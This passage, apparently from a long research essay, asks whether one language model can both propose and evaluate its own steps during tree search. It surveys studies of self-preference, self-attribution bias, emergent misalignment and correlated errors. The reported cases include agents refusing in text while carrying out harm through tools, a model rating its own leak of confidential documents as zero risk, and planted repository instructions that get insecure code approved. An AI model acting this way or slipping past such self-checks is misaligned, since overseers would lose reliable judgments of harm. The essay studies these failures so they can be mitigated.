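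Li, Fung and colleagues then had each model judge its own runs under the panel's prompt. The eleven models that had violations flagged between 61% (gpt-oss-20b) and 96% (Qwen3.6-Max-Preview) of them, for a total of 247 of 298, or 83%. The models weren't flagging every run. GPT-5.5 flagged 19% of its own runs as violations, compared with 21% flagged by the rest of the panel, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 39%, compared with 44%.

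This is the closest available match to a proposer and an evaluator that are one model, and it supports the hopeful argument fairly well. A search with these evaluators might have dropped about five out of six violations, provided that it had an honest branch to choose instead. Three differences from tree search would probably lower that figure:

- The judge read the whole run, including its results, not an unfinished branch.
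- The prompt asked about misconduct and stated that putting the target ahead of ethical constraints should score at least 3. A success score asks about the target itself, which is the very pressure that led the agents astray.
- The prompt presented the run as the work of "an AI agent", not as the judge's own earlier turns in the conversation, a format that can make a model more lenient.

An agent's text and actions can conflict even within a single response. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found cases in which agents refused a harmful request in their text while carrying it out through a tool, such as a database query. There were 219 such cases across six models even when the prompt stressed safety. An evaluator that reads only the written part of a thought might therefore see the refusal and miss the action.

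The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of divergence a "knowing–doing gap" and treats it mainly as a warning about tests that only ask models for moral judgments. In tree search, the same gap is useful as long as the model judges more strictly than it acts.

### Why one set of weights can do both

A model can use different parts of its network for different roles. Orgad, Wei and colleagues tested this by deleting weights (*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, 2026).

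They began with harmful answers from a version of each model whose refusals they had disabled. For each weight W, they calculated

I = W × ∂L / ∂W

where L measures how improbable the model finds those harmful answers. The result estimates how deleting the weight would change that improbability. A strongly negative value marks a weight that helps to produce harmful text. Orgad and colleagues set aside any weight that also mattered for ordinary tasks and changed the rest to zero. This removed at most about one weight in 100,000.

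The models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks that normally defeat refusals. They could still detect harmful requests, explain what was wrong with them and refuse them. The weights for these three abilities hardly overlapped with each other or with the weights for writing harmful answers. Deleting the refusal weights also left the ability to write harmful answers intact, so neither ability depended on the other.

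Safety training seems to have contributed to this separation. Across checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, the harmful-answer weights became separable from useful abilities mostly after the stage that trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Orgad and colleagues caution that deleting a weight can show that an ability needs it, but can't show that the weight contains the whole ability.

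Studies of the models' internal activity support this. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of whether they were harmful. *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama 3.1 8B the representations of harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers, closest to the output. On this evidence, an attack or a careless fine-tune could make the proposer more likely to suggest harmful steps while leaving the evaluator's judgment of harm mostly intact.

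After Orgad and colleagues deleted some of the models' weights, the models began to refuse even when the prompt only asked them to detect or explain harm. They gave their judgments again once the researchers started the answer for them. An evaluator that declines to rate a step may therefore still be able to identify the step as harmful.

### Consistency is not correctness

The mismatch between writing and checking also occurs on questions unrelated to harm. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example in which ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but chose false when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

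A model that always approved its own answers would look perfectly consistent, so the test included a random element. In some tasks, the program randomly asked the model for either a correct or an incorrect answer, then asked it to check that answer. The pair counted as consistent if the verdict matched the kind of answer requested. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 averaged 76%, and Alpaca-30B, an early open model, averaged 60%. This definition of consistency is still useful, although the models are old and their arithmetic errors are of historical interest.

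In one task, Alpaca had to write either a harmless or a harmful reply to a harmful question and then judge the reply. It was consistent only 51.6% of the time, even though its judgments of harm were 86% accurate. One likely reason is that a model told to write something harmful may write something harmless and then correctly call it harmless. This counts as inconsistent, even though an evaluator in a tree search should call a harmless reply harmless.

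Li, Shrivastava and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca only on pairs where the two roles agreed, and repeated this three times. Consistency on the harm task rose to 82.8% and the accuracy of the judgments to 97%. They point out that the rise in accuracy wasn't guaranteed, because a model can be consistent when both roles are wrong.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure that is closer to what a search needs. It compares the generator's and validator's scores across many candidate answers instead of checking one. The generator's score for an answer is log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the probability of writing the answer's first token. The validator's score is log( P(yes) / P(no) ) when the prompt asks if the answer is correct. The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two scores.

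For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.76 when it sorted things into categories and 0.58 when it looked for synonyms. In one disagreement, the model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked if olives were fruit.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator, which raised the two correlations to 0.94 and 0.77. This did not reliably make the validator better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 50 is chance, its score fell from 97.0 to 93.5 for categories and rose from 86.1 to 87.0 for synonyms.

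Nothing in these tasks was harmful, but the method shows the effect of perfect coupling between evaluator and proposer. If the evaluator ranks steps exactly as the proposer's probabilities do, its rating becomes another version of the likelihood term in Reasoning via Planning, and the second call to the model adds no information to the search.

### Some harms are easier to judge than others

An evaluator's disagreement with the proposer is useful only if the evaluator is right. In the RAIN experiments, the accuracy of self-ratings ranged from barely better than chance to 98%, depending on the model. Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm.

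In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers written by GPT-4o mini. One set of 300 questions asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and another set of 56 covered violence, crime and similar subjects. The models judged whether each answer was safe and whether it had features such as a refusal, an explanation or enough warnings.

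Raw agreement is misleading when almost every answer gets the same label. Two judges who each label a random 95% of answers safe will agree on about 90% of them. The study therefore reports Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judges' agreement on "safe", in English | Raw | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
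| Violence, crime and similar subjects | 92% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

For regulated advice, the judges did not share a standard for safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all. GPT-4o mini, which had written the answers, seems to have given all of them the same verdict in all six languages tested. This is not necessarily favoritism toward its own answers, since three of the other judges also varied their verdicts very little.

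Individual judges also gave different verdicts when only the wording changed. Across ten rewordings of each advice answer, alpha for the safety verdict ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that this judge was generally better at spotting what an answer contained than what it left out.

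That weakness would cause problems in a search, because the unsafe branch often omits something, such as a backup, a warning or a request for permission. A business agent's harmful steps also tend to resemble regulated advice more than violence. An evaluator may therefore be most reliable at judging the blatantly harmful steps that a safety-trained proposer rarely writes.

Agents that judged their own violations in ordinary office tasks recognized most of them. But they had a detailed scoring guide, and the violations usually broke a rule stated in the task. The judges of regulated advice had to decide for themselves what "safe" meant. An engineer can probably get better harm scores by writing down the rules that a branch must not break.

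### When the values themselves are damaged

In most of the cases so far, the proposer can recognize harm even when it produces it. Training can also damage a model's values more deeply. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful data from one narrow area, such as insecure code, tends to become harmful in many areas. If such a model rates its own branches, its judgment may be damaged along with its behavior.

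Early evidence suggested that emergently misaligned models could at least report that they were harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and later on correct data to reverse the effect. Across 15 models, the correlation between self-reported harmfulness and the harmfulness of the models' answers was 0.79.

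Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that whether a model trained on harmful data identifies as misaligned depends on the dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets, then gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice picked the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the aligned system every time.

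Their behavior differed much less. Each model answered 350 questions ten times, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). The versions that described themselves as misaligned gave at least one answer scoring above 3 on 87% to 93% of the questions. For the versions that described themselves as aligned, the figures were 65% for insecure code, 97% for security and 92% for legal advice.

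Weckauff and colleagues also tested whether the models recognized their own output. They showed each model one of its own answers and an alternative, one harmful and the other harmless, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The finance, sports and medical versions picked their own answer 99%, 93% and 88% of the time when it was harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code version picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The security and legal versions showed the same pattern.

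Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar but weaker result. The finance, sports and medical versions claimed between 67% and 90% of their harmful answers, while the other three claimed between 25% and 41%.

The insecure-code version was wrong about authorship when it described itself as less likely to write the harmful text, because it had written that text. Its answer therefore doesn't show that it is the better evaluator. An evaluator in a tree search has to rate a step, not describe itself or identify the step's author, so the models' harm ratings bear more directly on search than their self-descriptions do.

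Weckauff and colleagues also collected those ratings, using two tests. In one, each model read its own answer and predicted the score that an independent evaluator would give it. In the other, which is closer to what a search does, each model directly rated answers from all the models, including itself. The prompt attributed these answers only to "an AI system". In both tests, all six versions rated harmful answers as less harmful than GPT-4o mini did, and harmless answers as more harmful. The versions that described themselves as aligned were not noticeably better or worse raters than the others.

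Damaged values could explain this, because a model that treats harmful advice as normal may see it as mild and see a careful answer as odd. Regression to the mean could also explain it. An extreme score from one judge is usually partly noise, so a second rater will tend to score the same answer nearer the middle. The limits of the scale add to the effect, because a rater who disagrees with a score of 1 can only go higher. Having the original Qwen rate the same answers would help separate the two explanations.

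How these rating errors affect a search depends on how it selects branches. Suppose a model rates a severely harmful answer 4 instead of 5 and a harmless one 2 instead of 1. A search that compares branches still picks the harmless answer, because the harmful one is still rated higher, but a search that drops only branches rated 5 keeps the harmful answer. The version trained on risky financial advice was further off, typically giving a rating of around 3 to answers that GPT-4o mini had scored 1. If it also rated harmful answers near 3, the search would have almost no basis for choosing harmless answers over harmful ones.

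## Whether the evaluator favours its own text

A same-model evaluator rates only steps that the same model wrote. If language models judge their own writing too leniently, the evaluator could accept a harmful step that it would reject from another source. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how strong this self-preference is, and the main difficulty is distinguishing it from a fair preference for better text.

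### Preference or quality

Suppose a judge prefers its own answers to a weaker model's in 80% of comparisons. If its answers really are better that often, the preference may reflect good judgment without bias. Researchers can't distinguish bias from good judgment using the win rate alone, so they need a separate measure of the answers' quality.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each compared their own summaries of news articles with summaries by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, and even GPT-4 did so 25% of the time, so the researchers averaged over both orders. For any two models, the average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If the two judges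 had agreed about quality, the total could not have exceeded 100%, so at least some of the preference had to come from the judges themselves.

Panickssery and colleagues used the same experiments to test whether a model favors text because it recognizes it as its own. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship. The researchers call this initial evidence that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that they did not control for which summary was better.

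Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured quality by human votes from Chatbot Arena, which Pasch also used. They defined bias as how often the judge agreed with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other answer. For GPT-4 the two rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, a bias of 0.52.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because people sometimes pick the worse answer by mistake. They preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so a fair number of the votes against it may have been mistakes. If people picked the worse answer just 5% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with only 63% of the votes against GPT-4, compared with more than 99% of the votes for it, giving the judge a measured bias of about 0.37.

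### Own text or familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues also proposed a simpler explanation than recognition, based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because the model wrote it by picking probable tokens.

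Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six open models. Four of them favored the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the less surprising one, more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written either answer. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same preference when compared with people. *Play Favorites* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for self-bias, cites an earlier study that also found higher scores for low-perplexity text. On this account, a judge favors its own text because that text has the lowest perplexity for it.

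Which explanation is right hardly matters for most uses of a judge, but it does in a tree search, because a model could recognize all its candidate steps equally well and still find some more familiar than others.

### Two ways to control for quality

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. They looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. In the mathematics pairs, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

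Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. If its answer is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself (96%) are justified, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, wanted a measure that also worked for open-ended writing. They write the chance that a judge prefers its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better the answer is, b is the judge's bias, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer the answer with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average of

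σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

Three models from other families stood in for the unbiased judge. Their combined verdict matched human verdicts on 74 of 100 test pairs, so it is a rather rough standard.

Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, lower than the 54.5% it got from the three outside judges. Without this control, it would have seemed to favor itself mildly, because Llama gave it only 50.0%. The bias was largest in the smallest models, at 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

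Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of 25.6 points as a pretrained model but 0.2 points after chat training. This suggests that the bias can exist before safety training and need not grow with it, though this is only one model and chat training covers far more than safety.

### The missing comparison

There is a gap in the finding that judges back their own wrong answers. A judge that got a question wrong may simply not know the answer, in which case it might vote for any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. With no answer of its own in the pair, the judge could not favor itself. The measure of bias is then

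(vote for own wrong answer) − (vote for another model's wrong answer)

where each vote is the probability the judge gives to that choice, against the same better answer.

In 37,448 comparisons that repeated the set-ups of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The self-preference that remained varied widely between models and tasks.

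| Judge | Task | Cases where its own answer was worse | Average vote for its own answer | Left after the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 50 | 62% | 19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 50 | 21% | −4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 58 | 65% | 23 points |
| GPT-4 | Summaries, first news collection | 59 | 49% | −18 points |
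| GPT-4 | Summaries, second news collection | 104 | 47% | −23 points |

The last two rows repeat the kind of experiment that started the debate. When its own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for it than for another model's equally poor summary. These results depend on the judgment of a newer model, GPT-5, about which summaries were worse.

The control is a clear improvement but not perfect, because two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees, and a judge may prefer the one closer to its own reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so this is less of a concern for tasks with definite answers. Most of what looked like favouritism was therefore a failure to recognise a bad answer, and in a tree search that failure would remain even if the evaluator did not favour its own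 text.

### No premium in one study, more than a full rank in another

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found no sign of self-preference. In the experiment, five models described products, research papers and films, then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person. Every model judged every model's text, so the results form a five-by-five grid for each subject, with each model's verdicts on its own text along the diagonal.

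Żatuchin found that models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, after allowing for some models writing more appealing text and some judges liking model-written text more. To see if chance could explain this, he relabelled the judges in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of the relabellings gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.14). The 95% interval was −0.8 to 4.6 points. The test would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more but could easily have missed a smaller one.

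The models did share a preference for model-written text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so whether models share preferences matters to his business. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

A month later came strong evidence in the other direction, from current models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

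(average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote it)

Every judge ranks the same answer, so its quality can't explain a positive result in the usual way. All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect persisted without a scoring guide and weakened slightly when the models were named. It was about half as large in longer conversations with a simulated patient.

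These results conflict less than they appear to. Żatuchin's models compared their own text only with a person's, never with another model's, and the descriptions used the same facts. The doctors' questions left room for medical opinion. A model that believes one treatment is best will recommend it when answering and reward that recommendation when judging, even if it doesn't prefer its own style. Comparing ranks of the same answer doesn't distinguish this agreement of opinion from favouritism toward an author.

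An experiment that removed writing style supports this reading but doesn't prove it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated each other's selections from 1 to 7. Each model had recognizable habits, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. But the average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. If familiarity were the main cause, they argue, a model should still have rated its own habitual choices higher.

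Different models may also be biased in opposite directions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not involve the judge's own text. By Żatuchin's count of their results, eight of the 20 judges favored their own text and nine were biased against it. Yang and colleagues found that capable models were often among the more biased, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues had found less bias in larger models. An engineer therefore can't assume that a stronger evaluator will be fairer, or that a given evaluator favors its own text.

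### Why an equal bonus matters less in a tree

These studies compare a model's text with text from other sources. In a tree search, the competing steps are siblings (candidates that continue the same branch), and the same proposer normally writes all of them. If the evaluator adds an equal bonus to everything it wrote, the ranking of siblings stays the same, and breadth-first search keeps the same branches as it would without the bias.

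The bonus does not cancel out when the program compares a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose two branches deserve 0.55 and 0.50, and the program drops any branch that scores 0.60 or less. It should drop both, but a bonus of 0.10 raises their scores to 0.65 and 0.60, so it keeps the first and continues searching along it. Depth-first search in Tree of Thoughts uses this kind of threshold.

If self-preference raises every branch's score by the same amount, the ranking of the branches does not change. But a search that only ranks branches will still choose one when all of them are harmful. To reject them all, it needs a minimum score, and self-preference can raise a harmful branch's score above that minimum.

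A bonus can also distort what looks like ordinary ranking. If the program adds up step scores instead of averaging them, a bonus of 0.10 per step adds 0.20 more to a five-step branch than to a three-step one. In RAIN, the search that rates half-written answers for harm, an untried candidate starts at zero, so it has no bonus yet. In the earlier burglary example, a rating of −1 left the complying opening with a total of −0.5, below the refusal's 0.1. If leniency changed one of the two harm verdicts behind that rating, the rating would be 0 and the total 0.5, so the program would keep exploring the complying opening.

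The argument also assumes that the proposer wrote every candidate. An engineer might add a fixed option to each level of the tree, such as "stop and ask the user". If the evaluator rates this hand-written step at 0.60 and a risky step of its own at 0.55, a bonus of 0.10 for its own text puts the risky step ahead. The shared taste that Żatuchin describes could also put the risky step ahead, even if the evaluator had no preference for its own text, because the hand-written step would be the only candidate written by a person. Having the proposer rewrite that step in its own words would be an easy precaution.

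### When one sibling sounds more familiar

Familiarity can change the ranking of sibling branches, because some are more probable than others. In effect, it adds a likelihood term to the score, even in a scheme such as Tree of Thoughts that has none. This could help safety, because if training has made harmful steps improbable, they will tend to be less familiar to the evaluator and score slightly lower.

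The benefit depends on how the steps are worded. In this invented example, the evaluator adds 0.2 × ln(m) to each score, where m is the typical probability of the step's tokens. Because m is below 1, this lowers every score, but it lowers the score of familiar text less because its tokens are more probable.

| Pair | Step | Score without bias | m | Score with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Harmful shortcut in unusual wording | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
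| First | Harmless step in common wording | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Second | Harmful command in common wording | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Second | Careful step in unusual wording | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

In the first pair, the evaluator's preference for familiar text keeps the search from taking the harmful shortcut. In the second, it leads the search to a harmful command that it would not otherwise have chosen. Likelihood terms have the same weakness.

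Another reason to doubt the protection is that the evaluator sees only steps the proposer has already written, so the most improbable harmful steps seldom reach it. The harmful steps that do reach it are often fairly likely outputs for the model in that situation, so the familiarity penalty on them will be small.

Wataoka and colleagues speculate that a model like GPT-4 favors answers that follow its own policies when the quality is otherwise similar. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 began its answer by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings. It later preferred this answer to a plain list, although people had preferred the list. If the model's policies include caution, this preference could lead it to favor the more careful sibling branch. This fits with Pasch's finding that GPT-4o rated ethical refusals more favorably than users did. But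 Wataoka and colleagues did not test ratings of harm.

### When the step appears as the model's own turn

Self-preference concerns what the text is like. A separate bias depends on where the text appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept an action the same and changed only how they presented it to the model that rated it. They used three formats:

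- **New context.** The action appears in a user's message at the start of a fresh conversation.
- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in one response.
- **Later turn.** The action appears as the model's own earlier response, and the user then asks for a rating.

In tests of ten models on tasks that included writing code and using a computer, models often rated the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own turn. Every model showed this effect, though not on every task.

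For code, the researchers could check the ratings by running tests. They summarize the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing piece of code has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every passing piece is rated above every failing one, and guessing gives 0.5.

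The rating put a random pair in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a new context (AUROC 0.99), but about 11% of the time in the same turn (0.89) and 8% in a later turn (0.92).

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding half a point to every rating would not have lowered it. Instead, the models raised their ratings of failing code more than their ratings of passing code, which narrowed the gap. A similar pattern among siblings would mislead a search that only ranks them. However, the random pairs came from different programming problems, and the figures may differ for several attempts at the same problem.

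In a simulation where the model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it was shown in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts toward a higher risk rating were five to ten times rarer. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in a code repository that led the model to write insecure code. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as its own turn.

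The format had much less effect on ratings of another model's code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code as if it were its own earlier turn, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias therefore seems to depend on both the format and something particular to the model's own text. In some computer-use tests, however, ratings shifted noticeably even though the rating model had not written the actions. A developer who tests an evaluator only on another model's steps could easily miss the bias, because the evaluator always rates its own steps in a same-model tree search.

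### Whether a label is enough

Telling a model that it wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues kept the fresh context and changed only the stated author, average ratings typically differed by at most half a point on a ten-point scale.

Chae and colleagues appear to disagree. In the second part of their experiment, they labelled story selections, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Ratings were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of the selection's true source. Compared with no label, six of the ten models gave higher ratings for "own" and lower ratings for "another". Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

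The two results are closer in size than they sound. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call their shift small because the conversation format had much larger effects. Judging a story is also more subjective than judging code, so a label probably has more influence on it. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

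A rating prompt that says "evaluate your previous step" therefore carries some risk, mainly in open-ended tasks. Leaving the author out costs nothing.

### Separate calls and checks within a chain of thought

Standard Tree of Thoughts happens to avoid most self-attribution bias. It rates thoughts in separate calls, which match the new-context format because the evaluator has no earlier turn in which it produced the thoughts.

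An engineer can easily lose this advantage. Continuing the proposer's conversation with a question such as "how promising is that step?" is simpler to program and takes less compute, because the server can reuse its earlier processing of the text. Khullar and colleagues note both benefits. They matter especially in a tree search, where one level can need more than a hundred ratings, but continuing the conversation turns a new-context rating into a later-turn one. RAIN may have the same problem, because it shows the evaluator a conversation that includes the assistant's answer. Pasting that conversation into a new prompt should be safer than adding a question at the end of it.

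A reasoning model that checks its own step within a chain of thought is closer to the same-turn format, because it has just written the step and the check continues the same text. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating and found no consistent reduction in the bias. But they measured numerical ratings of finished code, whereas a reasoning model may question a half-formed idea before committing to it. The results give some reason to trust a separate rating more than an internal self-check, but they don't directly compare tree search with a reasoning model.

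### Ways to reduce the two biases

The remedy for self-attribution bias is mostly to start a new conversation for each rating, put the branch in the user's message and leave out who wrote it. The evaluator may still recognize its own style, so these steps do less to reduce self-preference.

Rewriting is one way to disguise style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a single style before the judges compared them. The bias of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. In a tree search, the same model writes all the candidates, so rewriting would mainly reduce differences in how familiar they are to the evaluator. It would also add a model call for every candidate, and a careless rewrite could remove the detail that made a step harmful.

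Judging each quality separately takes fewer resources. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, which cut self-preference by an average of 31.5%. A tree search could rate correctness, progress and harm separately, which would also give it a harm score.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning showed this preference least often. After Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and in Qwen models the bias tended to increase. The simplest explanation is that reasoning helps a judge find the right answer, which is useful but does not remove favoritism.

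In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it judged, to discourage unjustified votes for itself. The vector reversed up to 97% of those votes in Llama 3.1 8B, while a prompt reminding the model of the bias reversed none. But the three versions of the vector that reached 97% also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary. The version that reversed 93% seems to have made the judge vote against itself almost regardless of quality. Fine-tuning on examples of good and bad verdicts corrected only 49% of the unjustified votes but changed just 11% of the justified ones.

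Changing the model would also make it poorly suited to same-model self-evaluation if the change affected its judgment of harm, and Barzdukas and colleagues did not measure whether it did. Adjusting the threshold is less intrusive. An engineer can collect steps from the proposer, check independently which are acceptable, have the evaluator rate them in exactly the format that the search uses, and set the cutoff from those ratings. If the evaluator adds 0.10 to every rating, raising the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.70 restores the intended rule. No cutoff can correct a bias that raises the ratings of bad steps more than those of good ones, as self-attribution bias did for code, so the engineer has to address the prompt's layout before setting the cutoff.

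## Errors that proposer and evaluator share

An evaluator with no preference for its own text can still approve a bad step because it lacks the relevant knowledge or values. If the same gap led the proposer to write the step, the two share a blind spot. Hiding who wrote the step or starting a fresh conversation doesn't help, because the model would make the same mistake whoever wrote it.

### Rare words in the crosswords

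In the crossword experiments by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected some of its own correct boards because it didn't recognize rare words, so favoritism doesn't explain these errors. Without pruning, the search reached a correct solution in 4 of the 20 puzzles, including three that the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps.

Pruning still helped on average, since the search reached a correct solution in 7 puzzles with pruning and 4 without it. The program submitted only one of those 4 solutions because it submitted the deepest board it had explored.

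GPT-4 could presumably complete a word it didn't know because the crossing words supplied the letters. The branch was therefore right, and the search lost it only because the evaluator was wrong. A gap in knowledge is worse for safety when it leads the proposer to write a harmful step and also keeps the evaluator from flagging it.

### How correlation weakens the check

The earlier formula for false passes applies to errors of any kind. In the formula, p is the probability that the proposer errs, q is the probability that the evaluator would miss an error, and ρ is the correlation between the two events. In the earlier example, where p and q were both 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 raised false passes from 1% to 5.5%, which means the evaluator missed 55% of the proposer's errors instead of 10%.

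When p and q are equal, the share of the proposer's errors that the evaluator misses simplifies to q + ρ(1 − q). A better model has a lower p and q, but this share can't fall below ρ. If both probabilities drop from 0.1 to 0.01 and ρ stays at 0.5, the proposer makes a tenth as many errors, but the evaluator still misses about half of them.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

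These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure the share of a proposer's errors that an evaluator would miss. Suppose an evaluator checks a step by working out its own answer, and is wrong in half of the cases where the proposer is wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the evaluator passes 30% of the proposer's errors.

Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and a person's correlated at about 0.65.

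Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree because both are right:

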